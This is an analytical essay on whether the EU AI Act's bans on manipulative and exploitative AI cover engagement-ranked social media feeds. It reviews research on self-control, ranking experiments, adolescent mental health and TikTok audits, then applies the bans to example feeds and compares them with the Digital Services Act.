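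Platforms can add that personalised ranking is an ordinary commercial practice, used by shops, music services and newspapers. The European Commission accepts that using AI to tailor advertising to people's preferences is "not inherently manipulative". In 2025, Nannini, in *From Categorical to Contextual*, criticised a related confusion in the Act's rules on high-risk systems, between processing people's data and influencing their behaviour. The same distinction applies to feeds, since one can know a great deal about its users and use that data only to recommend recipes they like. This argument convincingly rebuts the claim that engagement ranking is manipulative by nature, but it doesn't rebut evidence that a particular ranker exploits its users' weaknesses, because a common practice isn't necessarily legitimate.

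The last argument is that the EU already regulates recommender systems specifically, in the DSA. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* says that the DSA gave the EU its first legal basis for holding these systems to account for how they shape the information environment. Some scholars have seen a corresponding gap in the AI Act, and a thesis by Fabbri has a section entitled "The Absence of Recommender Systems in the AI Act: a Missed Opportunity?" The manipulation ban does not name recommender systems, but it does not name chatbots either, and nobody doubts that it can apply to chatbots.

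The AI Act gives way to the DSA only where it does so expressly. Article 2(5) preserves the DSA's rules on intermediary liability, which limit when a platform is liable for illegal material its users post. A case about manipulative ranking would concern the platform's own system, so those rules shouldn't prevent it.

The arguments against inclusion therefore show that ranking for engagement is not always a manipulative technique, but they don't show that it never is. The deciding evidence is likely to come from inside the company. Suppose a platform tests two rankers, and the second increases viewing time almost entirely among people who have repeatedly tried to cut down. If the platform sees this result and launches the second ranker anyway, it will have difficulty arguing that the effect is incidental. An authority will find it hard to call the ranker manipulative if the extra viewing comes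 instead from people who say they are glad they stayed.

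## Do feeds distort choices and cause significant harm?

Both bans apply only if a system materially distorts someone's behaviour and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Scientists have long studied related questions, but seldom in the law's terms. The ideal study would give some people a feed that ranks posts for engagement and others a feed that ranks the same posts differently. It would record whether the first group made decisions they would not otherwise have made, and whether any of them suffered significant harm as a result. No published study seems to have done all of this. The best studies of distortion provide little evidence about whether it causes harm, and most studies of harm don't isolate the effect of ranking.

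### Do people use feeds more than they want to?

The most direct evidence of distortion comes from a 2020 experiment on self-control, reported in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). In the experiment, 1,933 American adults installed an app that measured how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The economists offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Other participants received a tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Using it was optional, but 89 per cent did, which suggests that most were not content with how much they scrolled.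 The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day (16 per cent) over 12 weeks.

Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants would have used social media for 48 fewer minutes a day (31 per cent less) without self-control problems. This excess use was under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

This fits the distortion condition fairly well, because the limits people set are evidence of how they would otherwise have behaved. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021), the first paper on the experiment, also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. This matters for the manipulation ban because people who underestimate how long they will stay are less able to make an informed decision about opening the app.

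But the experiment measured the use of whole apps, including messages from friends, and didn't test ranking. People also struggle to exercise, save money and eat well, so a failure of self-control doesn't show that an AI system caused it. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, though weighting the sample to resemble the US population raised the estimate of excess use. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. The experiment also predates most of today's short-video feeds.

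The evidence on young people's unwanted use is weaker because it relies on what they said in a poll, whereas the adults in the experiment restricted their own phones. In the French poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25, included in Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), more than eight in ten said they spent too much time on social media.

Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell addictive features from engaging ones. Their test is whether people would choose in advance to be without a feature they use in the moment. This test would be a good way to apply the Guidelines' distinction between exploitative design and the legitimate pursuit of engagement, but the researchers say it needs more research.

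### Does engagement ranking show people what they want?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing ranking itself in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten the platform's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

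The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary, where 0.2 SD is conventionally a small effect. Overall, people preferred the engagement ranking's tweets by only 0.06 SD, but they liked its political tweets 0.18 SD less than those in the chronological feed. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD).

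Twitter's experiments had found that people spent longer on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. If so, the ranking got people to spend much more time on the platform by showing them posts they barely preferred. This undermines the argument that time spent reliably measures what users want. It doesn't prove that the ranking distorted choices, because the participants only rated tweets and made no decision that the ranking could have changed.

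Some of the unpleasant content in feeds is evidently there because people like it, which helps the platforms' case. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what each person said they wanted, the result was less angry, but hostility towards the other side stayed at roughly the same level. The re-ranking mainly removed hostility towards the reader's own side.

The study covered a single point in time, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The platform has since replaced its ranking software.

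### What happens when researchers change the ranking?

For a while, the leading experiments on this question were those that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election and published in 2023. In one, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes. This doesn't prove that ranking has no effect on what people think.

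A later experiment on X showed why that doesn't follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Unlike the Meta researchers, the team could study the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between users who switched and similar users who did not.

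| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. This is probably because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out the alternative explanation that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment differed from the other participants in ways that made them respond differently.

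The results matter for the bans because the ranking changed which accounts people followed, and following an account is behaviour. However, a newspaper's front page can also change people's minds, and the experiment did not show that the ranking impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The researchers also found no significant effect on well-being.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. For a week, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down for some users and up for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

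On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts ended up about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, and those who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, but these changes were gone by the survey after the experiment. About 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

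That last figure supports the claim that ranking can influence people without their realising it. But a brief rise in anger is a long way from significant harm. The experiment may matter more for what a platform could do to prevent harm, because Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. If a platform can make its feed less hostile at so little cost to engagement, it will find it harder to explain why it didn't. (A larger study might still find some cost.)

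### Does social media harm adolescents' mental health?

Much of the argument about harm concerns adolescents. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* surveyed 1,195 young people in Melbourne every year. Among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, 6.3 more per 100 had high levels of depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than one hour (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

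The researchers call this increase small, but if social media use caused it, about one additional adolescent in sixteen would have high depressive symptoms, which few regulators would consider small. The link may not be causal, since distress may lead teenagers to use social media. The researchers measured use before symptoms and adjusted for other differences, but such adjustments are seldom complete.

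Some researchers think other studies have settled the question of cause. *The consequences of abuse, neglect and cyber-bullying* cites natural experiments, in which similar groups gained access to the internet or social media at different times. One used the spread of Facebook across American colleges, and others used the spread of broadband in European countries. They found worse mental health in the groups that gained access earlier, especially among young women.

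These studies are better evidence of causation than surveys, but poor evidence about the effects of ranking. Facebook began spreading across colleges in 2004, about two years before it had a news feed, and broadband brings much more than social media. The studies may well show that being online harmed young people without showing that engagement ranking did.

Other recent publications are more sceptical. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, a narrative review, notes that most of the studies it covers are observational and that older ones may not reflect today's recommender systems. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a study of teenagers in the English city of Bradford, estimates that a three-hour daily limit could prevent up to 13 cases of serious anxiety and depression symptoms per school, assuming the link is causal. It concludes that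 experiments are needed to establish whether it is. Punukollu, Unnam and Unnam (2026), in *Social Media Use and Mental Health Outcomes in Secondary School Students*, still describe the relationship as contested.

Part of the problem is that many studies measure only time spent. In *Time Out*, Sursely, Baran and colleagues (2025) looked for studies of adolescents that went further, and had to exclude 133 of the 217 they found because they measured only time. Such data can't distinguish a girl who spends three hours a day on a platform watching dance videos with friends from one who spends the same three hours watching videos about self-harm alone at night.

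Experiments that reduce people's social media use tend to find small benefits, mostly among adults. The payments in the self-control experiment improved well-being by 0.09 SD, mainly by making it easier to concentrate, but had no significant effect on depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues cite two other experiments in which deactivating Facebook or Instagram for several weeks produced gains of 0.09 and about 0.05 SD. They also estimate the welfare loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. If effects on individuals must be material, as the Commission holds, the loss per person would matter more than the total.

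### How quickly do feeds narrow to distressing content?

Averages over all users can't show what a feed does to somebody who is already unhappy. To study this, researchers set up test accounts that imitate a certain kind of user, then record what the platform recommends.

TikTok's feed adapts quickly. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran bots that rewatched and liked videos on a chosen subject and followed the people who made them. The feed usually started to favour that subject within 200 videos. Gaming videos came to make up 67 per cent of what the gaming bots saw, and food videos 52 per cent of what the food bots saw. Both subjects are harmless, and since the results differed even between them, they may not hold for distressing subjects.

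In a test by Amnesty International, a researcher operated three accounts in France, registered as belonging to 13-year-olds, and watched every video about sadness or mental health twice while skipping the rest. Within 20 minutes, almost all the recommended videos were about mental health, and up to half of them were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did within three hours.

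This shows what the feed can do, but few children would watch so consistently. Amnesty International therefore also ran 12 automated accounts, most of which replayed parts of that viewing history. When 4.9 per cent of the videos an account had watched were sad, almost 13 per cent of the next recommendations were. Watching videos about self-harm and suicide also led to more of them, but less than in proportion. The highest combined share of sad and self-harm videos was 21.4 per cent, well below the share the manual accounts saw.

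A larger audit suggests that how people watch videos affects their feeds much more than what they first search for. In January 2026, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week and collected 8,727 videos (*Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, 2026). Half the accounts began by searching for phrases that expressed distress, and half by searching for help. Whichever search they started with, accounts that then lingered on mental health videos got feeds with about 45 per cent mental health content. The share was 11 to 13 per cent for accounts that skipped such videos and 16 to 20 per cent for those that treated all videos alike.

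Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has lasting effects even on people who avoid the subject. Their design can't quite support this, because every account began with a search, so there was no comparison group to show how much of this content TikTok recommends without one. Their category of potentially harmful videos is also broad. It is mostly relentless positivity and self-diagnosis, with a smaller share of suicide and self-harm. The AI model that sorted the videos was only moderately accurate.

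Audits also conflict on whether TikTok protects children better than adults. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) found minimal differences between young people's and adults' accounts. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) collected 36,971 videos in France, Italy and Sweden, using accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. With passive scrolling, about 23 per cent of the videos sampled in France were harmful at every age, while in Italy the share was 28 per cent at age 13 and 49 per cent at 19. Searching for harmful subjects raised the harmful share to between 35 and 56 per cent, but it fell back once the accounts returned to scrolling.

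The "harmful" videos in those percentages fall into 13 categories based on TikTok's own rules, and the most common was sexually suggestive content. The AI model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators. The accounts also paused for a second or less between scrolls, so Saffari and Pierri measured what the feed shows users it has little data on, rather than how it adapts to people who linger on videos.

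Results like these date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that the results had changed significantly. The researchers also had to rewrite their code during the study because the platform kept changing. An authority that wanted to rely on an audit would therefore need a recent one, preferably repeated.

### From scientific findings to legal proof

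This evidence falls short of proving that a feed has broken either ban in three ways. The first is that a tiny average effect can be compatible with severe harm to a minority, and the bans protect individuals as well as groups. Suppose a feed lowers the well-being of one user in 100 by a full standard deviation and leaves the rest unaffected. The average effect is then only 0.01 standard deviations. A standard experiment would need more than 300,000 participants to detect it reliably, so the studies above would almost certainly miss it.

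Conversely, harmed people can't be identified from an average, so courts and coroners have to work from individual histories. A British coroner found that social media had contributed to the suicide of 14-year-old Molly Russell. According to Amnesty International, roughly 13 per cent of the 16,000 Instagram posts she had viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm. Allcott and colleagues mention *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a Los Angeles jury decided in March 2026 that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. Coroners and juries can therefore reach conclusions about one person while scientists still argue about averages. Neither case applied the AI Act's conditions, and an inquest doesn't decide legal liability.

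The effect of a platform also differs from the effect of its ranking. Someone who deactivates Instagram loses the ranked feed, but also friends' messages, strangers' comments and the pressure to post. The studies that compared different rankings on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and X did separate ranking from the rest, but they weren't about adolescents' mental health. Their results also depend on which rankings they compared. EU DisinfoLab cites an essay by Lum and Lazovich, who argue that an algorithm can be said to amplify something only relative to a baseline, and that no baseline is truly neutral. A chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because the ranking has already influenced whom people follow.

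This gap is somewhat narrower in law than in science, because an AI system can include the interface through which people use it. An authority may therefore not have to separate the effects of the ranker from those of autoplay or infinite scroll, though it would still have to separate the system's effects from those of other users' cruelty.

The last gap, between correlation and cause, is especially hard to close for feeds. If a sad teenager lingers on sad videos and the feed responds with more of them, her sadness causes what she sees, and what she sees may deepen her sadness. A survey would find a correlation between the two even if the videos had no effect on her. A platform can always say that she was already unhappy, and it will often be right. That defence is incomplete because a system can exploit an existing weakness, but an authority still needs evidence that the feed made things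 worse.

### What does "reasonably likely" require?

Both bans cover harm that is only reasonably likely, so an authority can act on a forecast. No single study has to prove both that a feed distorts choices and that this causes significant harm, because the authority can combine audits that show what a feed recommends, experiments on self-control, research on which age groups are most at risk, and individual cases that show how bad the outcome can be.

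"Likely" still means more than possible, and the Act doesn't specify whose risk counts. If a feed with 45 million users seriously harms one in 10,000, harm to any given user is very unlikely, but the platform can expect about 4,500 cases. The ban's reference to harm to "that person" favours assessing the risk to each individual, but the Commission's example of the well-being chatbot requires only that some users be at risk. Requiring a risk to only some users seems the better reading for a system that adapts to each user, since the people at risk are the ones it treats differently. Without the ban's other conditions, this reading would go too far, because almost any product with 45 million users will be involved in harm to someone.

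The test accounts don't show how many real children have feeds like theirs, and that is the most important number. If it is one in a million, significant harm may not be reasonably likely, but a platform would struggle to argue that if it is one in fifty. The published evidence gives an authority good reason to investigate. Without the platform's own data, though, the evidence of harm from ranking in particular is probably too thin to support a finding against the platform.

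### Which data would close the gaps?

The missing number is the share of users aged 13 to 15 whose feeds, over the past month, contained more than a certain proportion of videos about sadness or self-harm. The platform could probably find this by searching its own records, which could also show how long those feeds stayed that way and whether the children had tapped "not interested".

An authority would rely less on averages if it could see the platform's experiments broken down by type of user. Companies constantly test versions of their ranking on groups large enough to reveal effects that academics would miss. The useful results would be those for children, people who use the app late at night, and people who set time limits and then override them.

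A platform could isolate the effect of ranking by giving a randomly chosen group of users a feed that puts less weight on predicted viewing time, keeping everything else the same, and comparing them with users who have the normal feed. Surveying both groups about sleep, mood and whether they had meant to stay so long would also help to separate cause from correlation. Such experiments raise ethical problems if the company already suspects that one version is harmful, but it often has results from past tests that nobody has analysed for this purpose. Allcott and colleagues want independent researchers to have access to such data, with protections for users' privacy.

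An authority would also consider what the company could tell about its users. *#BigTech @Minors* (Hilbert, Cingel and colleagues, 2025) found that YouTube, Instagram and TikTok adjusted their recommendations to childlike behaviour after a single session, even when the account's stated age was false. If a company's ranking system can detect a child well enough to recommend children's videos, the company will find it hard to claim it could not have known a child was there.

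## How would the bans apply to particular feeds?

No court seems to have ruled on whether either ban covers a feed, but a German court may eventually have to. MediaLaws' *TikTok and X faces class action suit*, which relies on SOMI's own lawyers, lists a breach of the AI Act's ban on manipulative and exploitative systems among the claims against TikTok. That goes further than the risk-management and transparency claims EU DisinfoLab described.

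The German rulings so far concern laws other than the AI Act. MLex's *TikTok must change web-based recommender and reporting tools, German court rules* reports that one court ordered TikTok under the DSA to change parts of its website's recommender system, and TikTok has appealed. The Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed a collective action against X because it considered people's claims for data protection damages too different to bundle, according to Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026).

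Any answer about a particular feed is therefore partly a prediction. The table applies the bans to five feeds, assuming that a company runs each one in the EU and ranks its items with software that learned from data. These assumptions satisfy the first condition of both bans. "Not banned" means only that Article 5 does not apply, but other laws still might.

| Feed | Ban that fits better | Harm | Deciding condition | Likely result | What would reverse it | Basis |
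|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs matched to mood | Manipulation | Individual | Significant harm | Not banned | Endless depressing songs that make ill listeners worse | Guidelines (reversal: inference) |
| Short videos for adults | Manipulation | Individual | Significant harm | Probably not banned | Company data showing serious harm to some users | Inference |
| Body-image videos for a 13-year-old | Exploitation | Individual | Causal link to harm | Probably banned if company data confirm the link | Safeguards that really break up the repetition | Inference from a similar example in the Guidelines |
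| Loans or gambling for people in debt | Exploitation | Mainly individual | Exploiting the debt | Predatory loans banned, gambling probably banned | Offers that improve the person's finances | Guidelines for loans, inference for gambling |
| Inflammatory posts before an election | Manipulation | Mainly societal | Type of harm | Probably not banned | Evidence that the feed drives people to violence | Inference |

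### Songs matched to mood

In paragraph 134 of its Guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a music platform that avoids recommending too many depressing songs. The Commission concludes that significant harm is not reasonably likely, because users are only listening to music and the platform doesn't lead them into depression or anxiety.

The manipulation ban fits better than the exploitation ban because the platform responds to everybody's mood. The Commission doesn't say whether reading people's moods is a prohibited technique here. It could be if the platform does so secretly, since the Guidelines treat secretly reading customers' emotions to sell them more expensive products as manipulation. Playing gloomy songs to gloomy listeners also probably doesn't distort their behaviour. But neither point matters, because the ban can't apply without significant harm.

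The Commission's example includes an important safeguard, a limit on depressing songs. Suppose a platform has no such limit and learns that these songs keep a depressed woman listening for four hours a night. If her condition gets worse as a result, the Commission's reason for clearing the platform no longer holds. An authority would still have to prove that the platform used a prohibited technique and distorted her behaviour. Telling users about the mood matching and letting them switch it off would help the provider on both points.

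### Short videos for adults

TikTok is the obvious example, because the European Commission has already criticised its feed under the DSA, in preliminary findings that the company may contest. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

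The manipulation ban is the relevant one for most adult users, though the exploitation ban could protect an adult whose long-term depression counts as a disability. It is debatable whether TikTok's feed uses a prohibited technique, but some of the best evidence that it does is the weakness of its controls. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission, quoted in *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), says this is because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

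If the Commission's findings are right, TikTok will struggle to argue that its feed is lawful persuasion, which the Guidelines illustrate with recommendations based on "user preferences and controls". But weak user controls don't prove manipulation. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

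Distortion is easier to show, since many adults restrict their own use when given a tool to do so. The case is most likely to fail on harm. Most adults who stay on a feed too long lose part of an evening, and the bans do not count lost time as a harm. In paragraph 134, the European Commission gives the example of a companion app whose human-like design makes users more engaged without being likely to harm them seriously. More engagement is therefore not a significant harm in itself.

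The number of users doesn't solve this problem, because the Commission requires significant effects on individuals. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) puts TikTok's EU users at 170 million, but wasting a little of each user's evening would not meet that requirement.

The result could reverse if the company's own experiments showed that the ranking gave a small minority of users severe insomnia or anxiety. Similar users might, for instance, have slept better with a feed that ignored viewing time.

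TikTok's existing time limits would probably not help it much under the AI Act. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission found TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and it wants effective screen-time breaks instead. The Commission was applying the DSA, but the same evidence matters under the AI Act because a break that users skip doesn't make harm less likely. A limit that users set in advance and can't override until the next day would be much better evidence.

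### Body-image videos for a 13-year-old

Now suppose that a 13-year-old girl pauses over a few diet videos on the same app, so the feed shows her hundreds more. The European Commission described something very similar in November 2026. It said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that endless repetition of content about sadness, isolation or body image can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults.

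The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, focusing on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. These came from trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". Martin reports that officials told journalists such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. TikTok therefore can't answer an accusation under the AI Act simply by showing that each video was lawful, because the bans concern what the system does with the videos.

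The exploitation ban fits better, since the girl's vulnerability is due to her age and an authority would not have to prove a manipulative technique. The feed exploits that vulnerability if it has learned that worry about her body keeps her watching. The European Commission's Guidelines give the similar example of addictive reinforcement schedules aimed at young users. But that example concerns systems whose objective is to keep those users dependent, whereas this feed may have learned to do so without anyone intending it. Applying the ban here is therefore an inference.

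An authority would also have to identify the behaviour that the feed distorted. The girl might watch for two hours longer than she otherwise would have, or she might start skipping meals. Either could be enough if it led to significant harm. If the videos made her feel worse but did not change her behaviour, the ban would not apply, even though she had been harmed.

The causal link is likely to decide the case. TikTok could say that her friends, her family or an existing illness made her unwell. The company may have unusually good evidence about what its feed causes. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, into the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. Nasca was in a control group, about 10 per cent of users, that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

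If TikTok assigned people to that group at random, comparing the teenagers in it with those who received the changes could show how repetition affects them. Records of late-night viewing or searches about self-harm could reveal differences even if nobody surveyed the teenagers' mental health. A large difference would support the case against the feed. If the changes clearly reduced repetition but made no difference to the teenagers, that would be some of TikTok's best evidence in its defence.

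TikTok would find it hard to plead ignorance. The Commission says the company had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. Its weak age checks could also undermine any claim that it didn't know the girl's age. A Berlin court found in December 2025 that the checks for 13- to 15-year-olds were inadequate because they relied on a self-declared date of birth, according to MLex's *TikTok age checks for teenagers are insufficient, Berlin Court says* (2026).

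Breaking up the repetition would be the most valuable safeguard. TikTok already tries to do this through "dispersion", which mixes other subjects into the feed, but the Commission considers its techniques ineffective. The result would probably reverse if tests on young users showed that the feed switched to other subjects after a handful of diet videos and did not return to diet videos the next day. An opt-out would be a weaker safeguard, because a child who can't stop watching may never use it. Parental controls have a similar weakness because they require extra time and skills from parents, according to the Commission.

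### Loans and gambling for people in debt

The case for a ban is clearest for a feed that identifies people in debt and shows them ruinous loans first. It would fall under the exploitation ban, much like the European Commission's example of predatory loans advertised in low-income postcodes. The feed would distort people's decisions by leading them to take out loans they would otherwise have refused, and the harm would be financial and mainly individual. The Commission adds that such exploitation can also have societal effects, such as shutting disadvantaged groups out of financial services.

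A lender may still take account of someone's debts. Under the Guidelines, banking services that use a client's age or socio-economic situation do not exploit it if they comply with the relevant laws and are designed to protect and support vulnerable people. So the ban depends on whether the system uses the debt against the borrower. If the system instead recommended replacing three expensive loans with a cheaper one that the borrower could afford, the ban would not apply.

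The harder version is a system that nobody has told to look for debtors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform ranks advertisements by expected revenue:

expected revenue = probability of signing up × fee per sign-up

A lender pays the platform €40 for each new borrower. The system predicts that Carla, who is deep in debt, has a 5 per cent chance of signing up, and that David, who has savings, has a 0.2 per cent chance. The loan advertisement is therefore worth €2.00 to the platform if shown to Carla and €0.08 if shown to David. If an advertisement for shoes is worth €0.30 for either of them, the system shows David the shoes first and Carla the loan, so it targets a person in debt without any data that label her as such.

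The Commission does not automatically treat inadvertent bias as exploitation, so the case would depend on what the platform knew about the harm and whether it took steps to correct it.

Strümke and colleagues propose methods a platform could use to test whether its data contain enough information to reveal a vulnerability, whether its model treats vulnerable people differently, and whether the model has formed an internal representation of the vulnerability. For Carla, the second test would be the most useful. The platform could compare the advertisements it shows to people in debt with those it shows to otherwise similar people. It would have to look for debt specifically because, as Strümke and colleagues point out, vulnerability has no single marker and depends on context.

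The Guidelines have no example about gambling advertisements, so applying the ban to them is an inference. That inference seems justified if the system exploits the debt itself. If the system exploits a compulsion to bet instead, the ban could still apply on the basis of disability. Strümke and colleagues give the example of people whose risk-taking increases because of bipolar disorder, a long-term condition that could count as a disability.

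A platform could strengthen its defence by testing for this pattern and keeping high-cost loans and gambling out of the personalised ranking for the people affected. Verifying advertisers would also help. The European Commission called for this in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerned scam advertisements that exposed users to severe financial losses. But verification only keeps out dishonest advertisers, and people can still lose ruinous sums at a licensed casino. An option to block all gambling and loan advertisements would be useful, although a person desperate for money may not use it.

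### Inflammatory posts before an election

Suppose a feed gives so much weight to replies that, in the weeks before an election, furious political posts regularly rise to the top. The manipulation ban fits this case better than the exploitation ban, because voters in general are not a protected group. An authority would have difficulty proving a manipulative technique if the feed merely promoted whatever people replied to, but less difficulty if the feed had learned which fears kept each user arguing. The ban is not limited to commercial decisions, so distorting how someone votes, or whether they vote, could count. However, Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X did not show that ranking distorted anybody's vote.

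Even if an authority proved all this, the harm might be of the wrong type, because a more bitter campaign or less trust in the result mainly harms society. The authority could reply that the Act aims to protect democracy, and that paragraph 93 of the Guidelines calls for considering "systemic, indirect adverse impacts" as well as direct ones. But the European Commission also insists on significant effects on individuals, and says that broader societal harms may compound the harm to individuals in certain cases. The better reading, which no court has confirmed, is that damage to an election can make individual harm more serious but cannot replace it.

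Violence would change the result, because the manipulation ban also covers harm to people other than the user. If the platform learned from its tests that the ranking drove some users towards attacking election workers, and kept the ranking anyway, the likely injuries would clearly be significant harm. The Commission gives a comparable example under the exploitation ban, in which a chatbot uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views, including violence.

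A platform could defend itself by testing its ranking before the campaign and reducing the weight on replies if hostile posts rose too far. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment suggests that this need not reduce engagement much. Offering a chronological feed would also help, especially if the app remembered the user's choice. For political advertisements, the Commission says that complying with the EU's separate rules on targeting voters helps keep the ads within lawful persuasion. Those rules don't help with an angry post that nobody paid for and that the feed promotes because people reply to it.

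## Which other EU rules govern recommender systems?

A feed that Article 5 doesn't ban still has to comply with other EU laws. For large platforms, the most important is the DSA, which regulates recommender systems by name. Consumer and data protection law also apply, and in autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two laws that deal with addictive design.

### What the DSA requires of a feed

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
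|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | Interfaces that do not deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions |
| 27 | Online platforms | Terms and conditions that explain the main parameters of the ranking and any options for changing them |
| 28 | Online platforms that minors can use | Measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors |
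| 34 | Very large online platforms and search engines | An assessment of systemic risks at least once a year |
| 35 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | Very large online platforms and search engines | At least one option without profiling for each recommender system |

Articles 25, 27 and 28 exempt small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover.

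Article 25 bans manipulation without requiring significant harm, but it covers less than its wording suggests. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the UCPD or the GDPR covers, and that the UCPD covers most of what a business does to consumers. The Commission still used Article 25 in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly because X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts it had verified.

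Article 27 doesn't make platforms publish their weights. They have to name the most significant criteria and explain why some matter more than others, which leaves room for very general answers. According to a German judgment, OLG Bamberg's *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026), TikTok's terms mention factors such as likes, shares, comments, searches and popular videos. A linked page says the three main factors are user interactions, information about the content and information about the user. Somebody who reads all this still won't know whether finishing a video counts for more than liking it. (Nobody had asked the court to decide whether the explanation was good enough.)

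The option without profiling that Article 38 requires need not be chronological. Profiling means automatically analysing personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests. A feed that shows everybody in France the same popular videos involves no profiling, but it can still rank for engagement and scroll endlessly. Article 38 therefore lets people avoid personalisation, but not every technique that might keep them watching.

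### Why the DSA is easier to enforce

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, an authority can start with the platform's own records of the risks it assessed and the measures it took to reduce them, whereas the AI Act's bans require the authority to link the AI system to a distorted decision and that decision to significant harm.

Article 34 requires a platform to diligently assess the risks that arise from the design of its service, including its algorithms. These risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on minors, elections, and people's physical and mental well-being. A platform that never checks whether its feed repeatedly shows diet videos to 13-year-olds can breach Article 34, and one that finds a problem but adopts a remedy that doesn't work can breach Article 35. The authority doesn't have to show in either case that the feed harmed a child.

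Article 34 of the Digital Services Act also covers a wider range of risks than the AI Act's manipulation ban, including harm to society. For example, a feed that shows people furious political posts before an election probably doesn't fall under the ban, but Article 34 expressly covers electoral processes, so a very large platform has to assess and reduce the risk its feed poses to them.

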